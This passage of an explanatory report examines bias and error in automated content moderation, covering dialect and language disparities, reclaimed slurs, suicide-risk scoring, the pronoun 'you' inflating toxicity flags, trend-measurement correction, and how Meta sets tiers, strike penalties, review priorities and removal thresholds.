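The measurement may also be circular. The "-a" spelling of the n-word appears 15 times as often in the black-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones. If the detector uses that word to identify AAE and the classifier uses it to identify abuse, the detector will select the tweets the classifier flags, which would exaggerate the measured bias against ordinary AAE.

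Sap and colleagues partly avoided this by using 5.4 million tweets from people who had reported their own race. Their 2017 classifier gave tweets by Black authors an average probability of 20% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors. That ratio is about 1.5, compared with about 2.1 between dialects. The bias is therefore smaller without the detector but still present, perhaps because the Black authors often write in other styles.

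Newer studies often avoid the detector, which can exaggerate the bias, and instead use rules or a language model to rewrite standard English as AAE. This keeps the meaning roughly constant, but it can make the bias look too small because, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), such text understates the effects of real AAE.

### Has this changed with language models?

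The classifiers from 2019 are now mainly of historical interest, but recent studies find that language models still treat AAE differently. This is despite the fact that they process the whole sentence and are trained on far more text, which should make them less likely to treat one word as proof of abuse. All six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* favored standard English when continuing AAE text. Grammar triggered this tendency more strongly than other features of the dialect, so ignoring swear words wouldn't be enough to remove it.

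Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training by how much people would like them. On average, the reward models were 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences when the texts were in African American English (AAE) than when they were in white mainstream English. They also often scored the mainstream version of a text higher than the AAE version.

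A model that handles identity terms well can still be biased against a dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans positively when the prompt mentioned race, but made negative associations when only the dialect suggested race. A moderator that correctly passes "I am a Black man" might still flag a harmless sentence in African American English.

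A preference for one style doesn't mean the other is flagged as harmful, so this evidence doesn't show how often a current guard model removes ordinary AAE. The most direct recent evidence on moderation covers only slurs that members of a group use among themselves.

### Reclaimed slurs and in-group speech

In-group speech can look hostile to an outsider. Examples include mock insults between friends and reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group have adopted to express pride or friendship. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes that used a toxicity classifier on tweets by prominent American drag queens. The classifier scored many of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The drag queens were often using "mock impoliteness", a friendly way of preparing one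 another for real hostility.

A platform that treats toxicity as a measure of harm would penalise the wrong accounts. Those scores could be defended as partly a measure of rudeness, since a white nationalist can advocate terrible things politely and a drag queen's tweets might be ruder on the surface. But Jigsaw's definition of toxicity also requires that a comment be likely to make someone leave the discussion, and friendly teasing usually isn't.

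HateCheck, a set of test sentences from 2021, tests whether a classifier can tell harmless uses of a word from hateful ones, such as "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you". Sabadin and colleagues report that four classifiers of that time got only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed-slur sentences right, with two commercial services doing worst. The same four were almost perfect on harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea". Their training data probably included many friendly uses of common swear words but few of slurs.

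When Sabadin and colleagues tested a small version of Qwen3Guard from 2025, it still wrongly flagged 52% of the reclaimed-slur sentences, an improvement on the 60% to 82% error rates of 2021.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) cites *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) among studies showing that models also disproportionately flag reclaimed slurs in LGBTQ+ speech as harmful.

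But members of the same group don't agree on how to judge posts either. Chance and colleagues had 21 Black, LGBTQ+ and female raters judge 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) or the b-word. Each rater judged posts with a slur that targets their own group. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word.

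Raters also said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and if its author didn't. For the n-word and the f-word, Perspective's scores were closer to the raters' answers for authors outside the group. A classifier given only the text cannot determine which answer applies.

Chance and Chang used the same posts to test four moderation systems, including Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service, and four general language models. No system reliably agreed with the raters, and the moderation systems did about as well as the general models. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

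All the systems did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. However, raters agreed least about the n-word, so unreliable labels may explain some of this apparent failure. The general models, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2, are about two years old, so the results are weak evidence about the best current general models.

### The same text in German and English

Languages are easier to compare in one way, because researchers can translate a text and score both versions. For *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) translated 10,000 German tweets about Covid vaccines into English. Perspective's median score was 0.085 higher for the German originals than for the English translations. For Italian tweets, the median difference was almost zero (−0.006).

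Machine translation might have softened the German swearing, so the researchers also translated Italian tweets into German and English. The German versions again scored higher. Even German summaries of Wikipedia articles scored higher than English ones. The scores also looked faulty, because more than 10% of all tweets from German-speaking countries had one of ten exact values. This suggests that the higher German scores came from a technical problem with the model rather than from ruder tweets.

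At a threshold of 0.7, a site would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. In the invented forum above, raising every score by 0.1 would less than double the number removed at that threshold. The German bias had a larger effect partly because it was greater for tweets with high scores. Some of that pattern is automatic, since a tweet that Perspective scores too high in German will have both a high German score and a large difference from its translation. But the tenfold increase in removals doesn't depend on that pattern.

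These results are from 2022 and 2023, and Jigsaw sometimes updated Perspective without announcing it, so they may not describe the version that is about to close. The Hindi example is older and covers only one word. Together they show that the same service could score one language too high and another too low, so comparisons of toxicity between countries could be badly wrong.

### Five systems in eleven languages

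In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published a broader test of open systems, using English HateCheck and versions in ten other languages that native speakers had written or checked. The hateful sentences contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless ones resembled hate speech, for example by naming a group or quoting abuse to criticise it.

The five systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, a moderation model trained in 17 languages. These are the error rates of the two strongest systems in five of the languages:

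| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Dutch | 25% | 10% | 59% | 2% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 61% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

The researchers also calculated AUC, a ranking measure that, unlike error rates, doesn't depend on the threshold. They compared it with how well individual native speakers labelled the same sentences, giving equal weight to hateful and harmless ones. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. Even the best English result, PolyGuard's AUC of 0.87, was well below the native speakers' 0.99.

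Three of the four exceptions were in French, probably because the human standard was unusually low rather than because the systems understand French especially well. The French raters had themselves called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful.

Larger models helped most where systems already did fairly well. In nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so the sentences weren't unusually ambiguous.

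The test has some limits. The guard models are designed mainly to screen requests to chatbots, not to find hate speech, which may explain some of their false alarms. The five systems have at most about 8 billion parameters each, so the best general language models of late 2026 might do much better. The researchers also have ties to a company that sells a different approach to detecting harm, although they didn't test its product and they released their data.

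### Why one language can get both errors

The uniform shift in the forum example makes one error more common and the other less common. Dialect B's harmless comments cross the threshold more often, but so do its harmful ones, so the forum also misses less abuse. A system makes both errors often when it can't tell harmful and harmless texts apart. Suppose a classifier reads language A well and language B badly, and a site receives 100 harmless and 100 hateful posts in each:

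| Language | Threshold | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 0.3 | 70 | 20 |
| B | 0.5 | 45 | 40 |
| B | 0.7 | 25 | 65 |

No threshold for language B comes close to the results for language A.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that this happens because systems classify messages by their form rather than by what they do. A post that quotes a slur to condemn it looks like hate speech, while a calm statement that a group doesn't deserve rights may not. A system that relies on vocabulary gets both wrong, and if it was trained on little text in a language, it has fewer other clues to correct the mistake.

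The paper uses PolyGuard's results in Arabic as an example because PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences there than in any other language and missed more hateful ones than in any language except Hindi. Only the finding about missed hate is well supported. In the paper's own statistical test, the differences between languages in PolyGuard's false positives were no larger than chance would produce, while the differences in missed hate were larger than that, even without Hindi. PolyGuard does make both errors often in Arabic, but it may not over-flag Arabic any more than German or Spanish.

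With any of the tested systems, a platform that published only its false positive rates would appear to treat Hindi speakers best, even though it missed the most hate in Hindi. The word list flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences, its lowest false positive rate in any language. But it missed every hateful one, because its Hindi words were in Devanagari script and the test sentences were in Latin letters, as much Hindi online is. All three guard models also flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi and missed the most hate.

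## Which topics and forms of harm does the scale misjudge?

Harm scores are least reliable when a text's wording is a poor guide to its harm. Classifiers tend to score harmless comments too high when they contain slurs or address someone as "you", and to score hatred too low when it is expressed in ordinary words. They can identify posts about suicide but often misjudge how much danger the author is in. Most of the evidence comes from English, so a lack of training data in other languages can't explain these errors.

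### How much danger is someone in?

Someone who writes "I wish I wasn't here" and someone who writes that they have chosen a night are both talking about suicide, but they need different responses. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested whether moderation scores can tell such posts apart. They collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and a psychiatrist sorted the posts into four levels:

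| Level | What the post contains | Response it calls for | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide with no sign of risk to the author, such as worry about a friend | Making sure help is available | 127 |
| Ideation | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without a plan | A conversation, a safety plan and follow-up | 54 |
| Behavior | Thoughts about a method, or access to one | Prompt evaluation and limiting access to means | 123 |
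| Attempt | A recent or imminent attempt, or a goodbye | Emergency care | 212 |

OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns self-harm scores instead of levels, so the researchers converted the scores to levels. In the simpler of two methods, they took the higher of the scores for self-harm and self-harm intent, and set the boundaries between levels at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70. The other method used a weighted average of three self-harm scores and did slightly better.

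The better version reached an F1 of 0.860 when the two lower levels were merged into "low risk" and the two upper ones into "high risk". That is only modestly better than the 0.787 a program would score by calling every post high risk, since 335 of the 516 posts were high risk.

The endpoint did much worse at telling all four levels apart. Its macro F1 was 0.395, compared with 0.238 for random guessing. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each level, so the 54 Ideation posts count as much as the 212 Attempt posts. The endpoint scored 0.71 on Attempt but only 0.18 on Ideation, and it labeled 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts as Attempt. A platform that treated all of these posts as emergencies could exhaust crisis services and discourage people from seeking help again.

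The cut-offs are partly responsible, since the researchers chose them by eye and a higher boundary for Attempt would have put fewer posts in that level. But the scores for neighbouring levels overlap so much that no set of cut-offs would separate them cleanly. We'd expect this overlap if the score is a probability and not a measure of severity, because a post about passive thoughts can belong to the self-harm category as clearly as one about an attempt.

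The psychiatrist also wrote a prompt that defined the levels and gave examples, such as "I want to die" without a plan for Ideation. With this prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a macro F1 of 0.562. It also did better on quadratic weighted kappa (0.696 against 0.604), which penalises each mistake by the square of the number of levels it is off. Claude Fable 5, a larger model, reached a macro F1 of only 0.520, and asking Haiku to reason step by step lowered its score to 0.435. In separating high from low risk, Haiku scored 0.836, slightly below OpenAI's endpoint. No method scored above 0.324 on Ideation.

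This comparison probably overstates how well the prompt performs, because the same psychiatrist wrote the definitions and the prompt and assigned all 516 labels. He wrote the definitions and prompt before labelling anything, but a prompt will tend to match labels based on the same definitions. Two colleagues relabelled 20 posts and never differed from him or each other by more than one level. That is encouraging, but 20 posts are too few to establish how reliable the other labels are. The comparison also changes both the system and the instructions, so it can't isolate the effect of the definitions. To do that, the researchers would have to give the same models a prompt that named the levels without defining them.

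The researchers' sample favoured posts that seemed to belong to under-represented levels, so the 41% labelled Attempt doesn't show how common such posts are on the forum. Nobody knows what happened to the people who wrote the posts, so the study measures agreement with a psychiatrist's reading of a post rather than the writer's actual risk.

Krishnan and colleagues also tested the systems on 405 single sentences written by a clinician, including harmless ones such as "My shoes are tied." The endpoint's F1 for high risk was at most 0.43, while the prompted language models scored between 0.84 and 0.93. The researchers attribute the low score to false alarms, but the endpoint must also have missed some of the 135 high-risk sentences, because catching them all would have scored at least 0.50, even if it had labeled all 405 sentences high risk.

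### Why does "you" look toxic?

An ordinary pronoun can also raise a harm score. *"You" Is Not Toxic*, published in October 2026, compares language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million comments from the Civil Comments archive. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 answered the question that the raters had answered, with the same four options. The table shows how often each labeller flagged comments that most raters had called non-toxic:

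| Labeller | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| A single human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

The pattern held among comments of similar length, even though longer comments have more room for both "you" and insults. The Claude models also flag far more comments than the crowd does. When the researchers limited seven language models to flagging as many comments as the crowd did, each still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none.

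To test whether the word "you" was itself responsible, the researchers replaced it with "they" or "them", "your" with "their", and so on. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the version with "they". Among replies that hardly any raters had called toxic and that were at least two levels down a thread, the edit reduced the share Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised the share flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%. Paraphrases that kept the meaning and tone produced a similar drop, so awkward grammar doesn't explain the result.

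Some of these flags may be reasonable. Haiku classified "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" as toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". No rater had called the original toxic, but it is an insult, and insulting someone to their face is arguably worse than insulting someone absent. No human judged the edited comments, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the change is justified. The argument about insults doesn't justify flagging the comment that recommended an article.

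The error could also lead a researcher to conclude, wrongly, that arguments get nastier as they go on. People deep in a thread are usually answering one another, so they say "you" more often. In this archive, second-person words appear in 23% of harmless opening comments and 61% of harmless comments six or more replies down. If a model flags 10% of harmless comments without these words and 30% of those with them, it will flag about 15% of the harmless opening comments and 22% of the deep ones.

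Haiku produced this kind of result. The toxic share of comments falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply under the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points under Haiku's. Rewriting the pronouns in a 5% sample of the archive removed two-thirds of the difference between the two trends, and all of it when the researchers compared only comments within the same thread.

The raters saw each comment without the one it answered, so they might have missed hostility that was clear in context. But other raters who did see the earlier comment also found no rise. Showing Haiku the earlier comment made its false rise larger, as did telling it that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself. Letting it reason for longer increased the false rise even more.

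Most research on toxic threads used Perspective. The researchers couldn't get access to it, so they used Detoxify instead and found almost no false rise in toxicity. Detoxify also over-flags "you", but by only a few percentage points. Researchers who replace Perspective with a language model may therefore wrongly conclude that long arguments turn toxic, when only their measuring tool has changed.

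### Hate without slurs, and slurs without hate

Implicit hate speech attacks a group without slurs or swearing, for example by tying people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. Counterspeech, which challenges hatred, often repeats the hateful words. A system that relies on vocabulary can therefore misjudge both.

In a 2025 audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues compared datasets that contain different kinds of hate. HateXplain contains short posts with mostly explicit hate, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults.

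| Service | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

All five services missed more hate in SBIC and wrongly flagged more harmless posts in HateXplain. The two datasets also differ in their sources and in how raters defined hate, so wording may not explain the whole difference. The tests date from 2024, before OpenAI replaced its moderation model in September.

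Hartmann and colleagues also masked words to estimate how much each contributed to a mistake. Identity terms again made harmless texts more likely to be flagged, while "lucky", "brave" and "health" made hateful texts more likely to be judged harmless. Sometimes the subject alone seemed to be enough to trigger a flag. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people from ToxiGen, although only 200 were hateful.

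Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses and recorded explanations for the errors. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the explanations for each service's misses. Among the explanations for false positives, counterspeech made up 6% to 9% and reclaimed slurs up to 10%. These shares don't measure how often a service flags counterspeech, because they also depend on how much counterspeech the collections contain. Some of the false positives were probably correct flags, since the two researchers judged 2% to 13% of them, depending on the service, to be hateful.

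Political incivility is also hard to score, because a politician can call an opponent a traitor to the country in formal language. Hartmann and colleagues, in their review of research using Perspective, report that Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) tested it on tweets by members of the US Congress. Measured against people's judgements of incivility, Perspective's F1 was at most 0.33 at any threshold, so no threshold could bring both precision and recall above 33%.

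F1 also tends to be low when the thing being measured is rare. At most about 20% of the tweets can have been uncivil, because a threshold that flagged every tweet would otherwise have had an F1 above 0.33. The scores may still have ranked uncivil tweets somewhat above civil ones, but they were a poor basis for deciding which tweets were uncivil.

Perspective's makers designed it to detect toxicity, so researchers who used it for something else are partly at fault. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues gave an early warning in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021). They had people rate American news for civility and found toxicity models inadequate for analysing it. Political researchers still use the tool. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used Perspective to score posts and replies from the 2024 US presidential election and test whether partisans are toxic among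 themselves or mainly towards opponents. The comparison could mislead if partisans attack opponents with crude insults, which Perspective detects, but attack their own side in politer language.

### Words that usually accompany harm

In each of these cases, the system seems to rely on a signal that often accompanies harm but doesn't prove it. People in danger of suicide write about it, but so do people worried about a friend. Someone insulting another commenter will probably say "you", as will someone recommending an article.

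The opposite problem is worst for harms that need no unusual words. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", sent to a 13-year-old. The same message may be part of grooming if an unknown adult sent it, or about a surprise present if an older sibling did. They know of no public test set that pairs identical messages in harmful and harmless contexts for grooming, coercion or scams, so nobody can say how often current systems get them wrong.

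Some results don't fit this pattern. The classifiers that misjudged reclaimed slurs rarely misjudged harmless swearing. In conversations between people and chatbots, a single "you" didn't make Haiku more likely to flag a safe message, possibly because most safe messages there address the other party. More capable models aren't always better, since Haiku and Sonnet made far more mistakes over "you" than Detoxify did. Better instructions seem to have helped with suicide risk, but they made the false rise in threads worse.

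### Why agreement with raters hides these errors

Developers usually check a classifier by measuring how often it agrees with human raters, but the overall rate doesn't show which texts the two disagree on. In the suicide study, a simple word-counting program had the second-highest accuracy of all the methods, 56.8%, although it never put a post in the Ideation level.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* gives an example of how classifier errors can create a false trend. Suppose raters label 10% of comments toxic at every depth from 0 to 6 in a thread. A classifier catches 80% of the toxic comments, but it also flags 5% of harmless comments at the top of the thread and one percentage point more at each level down. If the depths are equally common, the classifier agrees with the raters on about 91% of comments, yet the share of comments it flags as toxic rises by 0.9 percentage points per level.

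The paper proves a general formula for such trends:

measured trend = (TPR − FPR) × true trend + effect of uneven false positives + effect of uneven true positives

TPR is recall and FPR is the false positive rate. If the classifier's errors are equally common at every depth, the last two terms are zero on average. The measured trend is then weaker than the true one but has the same direction, as long as TPR is higher than FPR. Only error rates that vary with depth can create or reverse a trend. False positives caused about 90% of the difference between Haiku's trend and the crowd's.

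Overall agreement barely limits these errors. Even a classifier with a kappa of 0.9, which most researchers consider excellent, could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65 on these comments. Choosing the model that agrees best with raters can also produce the wrong trend. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100, it agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma 3 (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26), but its ratings showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's and the crowd's showed it falling.

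The usual statistical correction divides the measured trend by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate to undo the weakening, but this also enlarges any false trend. For Haiku, the correction increases the measured rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

### Correcting a trend with human labels

The paper's own correction, Threadsafe, pays for human labels where they are most useful. It begins with a small sample of human labels and uses them, along with the language model's scores and each comment's place in its thread, to predict how likely every comment is to be toxic. It then chooses more comments for people to label, favouring those that affect the trend most and are hardest to predict. After each of four rounds, it updates its predictions. In simplified form, the final estimate is:

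trend = Σ *wp* + Σ *w*(*z* − *p*) ÷ π

The first sum covers all comments, and the second covers only those that people labelled. For each comment, *w* is its weight in the trend, *p* is the predicted probability that it's toxic, *z* is the human label (1 for toxic, 0 for not) and π is the chance that the method would select it for labelling. If a comment has a predicted probability of 0.2 but people label it toxic, the prediction was too low by 0.8. If that comment had a one-in-ten chance of selection, it represents ten comments, so the correction is 8 before it is multiplied by *w*.

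These corrections cancel the prediction errors on average across all possible samples, however biased the language model is. A bad model only makes the estimate less precise. In simulations, 1,000 human labels were typically enough to rule out Haiku's rise, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no trend.

Threadsafe corrects a researcher's estimate of the trend but does not change the scores of individual comments, so a site that used Haiku as its moderator would still flag the comment recommending an awesome article.

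## How do platforms choose their tiers and thresholds?

Platforms sort violations into tiers according to which harms they most want to prevent. They move their thresholds when a crisis, a new policy or a shortage of reviewers changes how they weigh missed violations against wrongful removals. They seldom publish these thresholds. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has disclosed a good deal about its tiers, review queue and error rates, and in one case journalists reported the actual thresholds.

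### Meta's two tiers of hateful conduct

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion, disability, sex or sexual orientation. It sorts these attacks into two tiers of severity:

| Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|
| Comparing people to insects, microbes or savages | Calling for a group's exclusion or segregation |
| Calling them murderers, terrorists or sexual predators | Insults about honesty, intelligence or dirtiness |
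| Hoping they die or catch a disease | Saying that a group makes you vomit |
| Slurs, Holocaust denial and mockery of hate crime victims | Cursing at a group |

Meta removes both Tier 1 and Tier 2 attacks on most groups. It protects refugees, migrants and asylum seekers only from Tier 1 attacks, so for these groups the tier determines whether a post stays up.

In January 2025, Meta revised its "hate speech" policy and renamed it "hateful conduct". Under the old policy, calling a group thieves or bank robbers was a Tier 1 attack. "Basic criminality" is now a Tier 2 insult, while calling a group murderers is still Tier 1. Because the policy protects immigrants only from Tier 1 attacks, "immigrants are thieves" no longer breaks it, but "immigrants are murderers" still does. Meta also removed comparisons with dirt from Tier 1, and the closest rule is now the Tier 2 ban on insults about dirtiness.

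Meta removed other statements from the scale altogether, including "I hate" or "I don't like" followed by a group, calling transgender people "it", comparing women to household objects, and claiming that a group doesn't exist. The new policy also lets people call others mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and cites political and religious debate as the reason. That reason concerns the value of the speech and has little to do with how much the insult hurts. A researcher who used Meta's tiers to measure harm would therefore rate some sentences as less harmful only because the policy changed.

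### From a violation to a penalty

Meta can also give the author of a removed post a strike, a mark against the account. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, this depends on the post's severity, context and age. Meta ignores most violations posted more than 90 days ago, but it goes back four years for more severe ones. Strikes expire after a year. Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists the usual penalties on Facebook:

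| Strikes | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | A warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for 1 day |
| 8 | The same for 3 days |
| 9 | The same for 7 days |
| 10 or more | The same for 30 days |

People who continue to break the rules eventually lose their accounts. Bickert (2023), Meta's head of content policy, explained in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* that the company had stopped restricting people so quickly partly because it knew it made mistakes. Waiting until the seventh strike to restrict people protects them well against random mistakes, but less well if a classifier misreads their dialect, because the classifier may then make the same mistake seven times.

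Meta gives "severe" strikes for more serious violations, and a user can lose access to advertising or live video after the first one. According to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, Meta told its Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions, that every violation of its policy on dangerous organisations counts as severe. Severe strikes don't follow the hateful conduct tiers. A 2022 review of Meta's conduct in Israel and Palestine, which Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR, lists hate speech and incitement to violence among the violations Meta considered less severe. Praising a banned group could therefore bring a heavier penalty than a Tier 1 attack. This may be partly because Meta builds legal obligations concerning terrorist organisations into its policies.

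For the worst violations, such as child sexual exploitation, Meta can disable an account after one post. YouTube normally terminates a channel after three strikes within 90 days, but its published rules also allow termination after a single case of severe abuse. On both platforms, ordinary strikes count equally, whether the violation is minor or moderately serious.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta acted on these threats only after she complained to employees she knew. It had already restricted the account ten times, but only from broadcasting live, because Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The Board upheld the permanent ban and criticised the lack of a penalty between restricting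 live broadcasts and banning an account permanently. It also found that Meta set the threshold for the 30-day restriction at five strikes in one guide and ten in another.

### What do reviewers see first?

Credible death threats rank near the top of almost any severity scale, but the ranking helps the target only if someone reviews the threat in time. In *Hard Questions* (Schultz, 2018), Facebook's head of analytics defined the total impact of bad content as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view. He added that the company couldn't numerically compare the impact of terrorist propaganda with that of child abuse images, for example, but could decide which to handle first.

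Four years later, Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, described a Meta system that did use numbers:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Meta assigns a severity number to each type of violation. The constant, which is added to the expected number of viewers, stops severe posts with small audiences from dropping to the bottom of the queue. Suppose a threat has a severity of 10, an insult has a severity of 1, and the constant is 1,000. A threat that 50 people will see scores 1,050 × 10, or 10,500, and an insult that 9,000 people will see scores 10,000. Without the constant, the insult would lead by 9,000 to 500. The paper doesn't give Meta's actual constant or severity numbers.

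The severity prediction also accounts for how likely a violation is. Many classifiers score each post, most of them for one kind of violation. The system rescales each score according to how severe posts with similar scores have recently turned out to be, counting harmless posts as 0, and then uses the highest result. A post with a 10% chance of being a threat with a severity of 10 and a post that is certainly an insult with a severity of 1 should both get a prediction of about 1. The system also adds a margin for uncertainty, so that reviewers see some posts from classifiers with a short track record. It updates its estimates every five minutes and puts the posts whose integrity value is rising fastest at the front of the queue.

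In an August 2021 test, this method achieved 13% more integrity value than Meta's previous system with the same number of reviewers, although the true gain could plausibly have been from 1% to 25%. The result also depends on Meta's severity numbers, so rating a threat as more or less severe could have changed it. At the end of that year, about 15,000 reviewers were handling more than 2 million posts a day, or roughly 133 each.

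In its guide to review, Meta still names severity, virality and likelihood of violation as the main factors, but it defines severity as how *likely* a post is to lead to harm. Taken literally, this definition would rank a post almost certain to hurt someone's feelings above one with a small chance of getting someone killed. Meta probably doesn't intend this, since it also gives priority in the guide to posts that could cause harm offline.

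According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company's systems may remove a post without human review if they rate it as nearly certain to break the rules, and send less certain cases to human reviewers.

### Fewer automatic removals after January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automatic filters would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, and that Meta would act on less severe ones only after someone reported them. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him as saying that the filters would also need "much higher confidence" before removing anything.

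This was nearly the opposite of an earlier plan. VentureBeat reported that Ryan Barnes, a Facebook product manager, had told reporters the company expected to use more automation for less severe violations, especially those that weren't spreading. Either plan can make sense, since the earlier one saves human judgement for the most important decisions, while the newer one uses machines to search for the posts that are worst to miss. A user's report is also extra evidence that a mild post breaks the rules. But relying on reports requires someone willing to make them, which is unlikely in a private group whose members all enjoy the abuse.

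According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. It then switched off some error-prone systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review. By the end of March, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75%.

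SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objects that Meta makes fewer mistakes partly because it looks for fewer violations. For example, if 150 of 1,000 removals are wrong, halving removals would leave 75 mistakes even if the system were no more accurate. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018, and that spam removals fell by half.

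Precision, the share of removals that were correct, doesn't have this problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of between 80% and 90%, so precision has probably improved, but perhaps by only a point or two. Meta also points out that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content, but that could still mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts and comments, and there are hundreds of billions of these each quarter.

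Evidence about misses is weaker. Meta doesn't report recall. It publishes prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Most categories have changed little since 2024, but violent and graphic content on Facebook has roughly tripled:

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
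| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Changes to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The higher thresholds probably contributed, since Meta gave them as one reason for the first increase. But we can't tell how much, because Meta changed how it labels the samples during the same period. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next report onwards, which makes comparisons over time even harder.

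The figures for hateful content also depend on Meta's current policy, because Meta counts only what breaks it. A post such as "I hate Catholics" presumably stopped counting when Meta dropped such statements from its list of attacks. Prevalence could therefore stay level, or even fall, while people saw more of the speech that the old policy prohibited. Removing that post would also now count as a mistake, although it used to be correct.

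Outside organisations have mostly had to rely on Meta's own numbers. In *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement. It projected this figure from Meta's announcement and did not measure what happened afterwards.

### One filter, three thresholds

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023) reported in *The Wall Street Journal* article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* that Meta's managers made its automatic filters stricter, then tightened them again only in the Palestinian territories. According to Ynetnews' summary of the report, *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta cut the threshold from 80% to 40% across the region, and then to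 25% for Palestinians.

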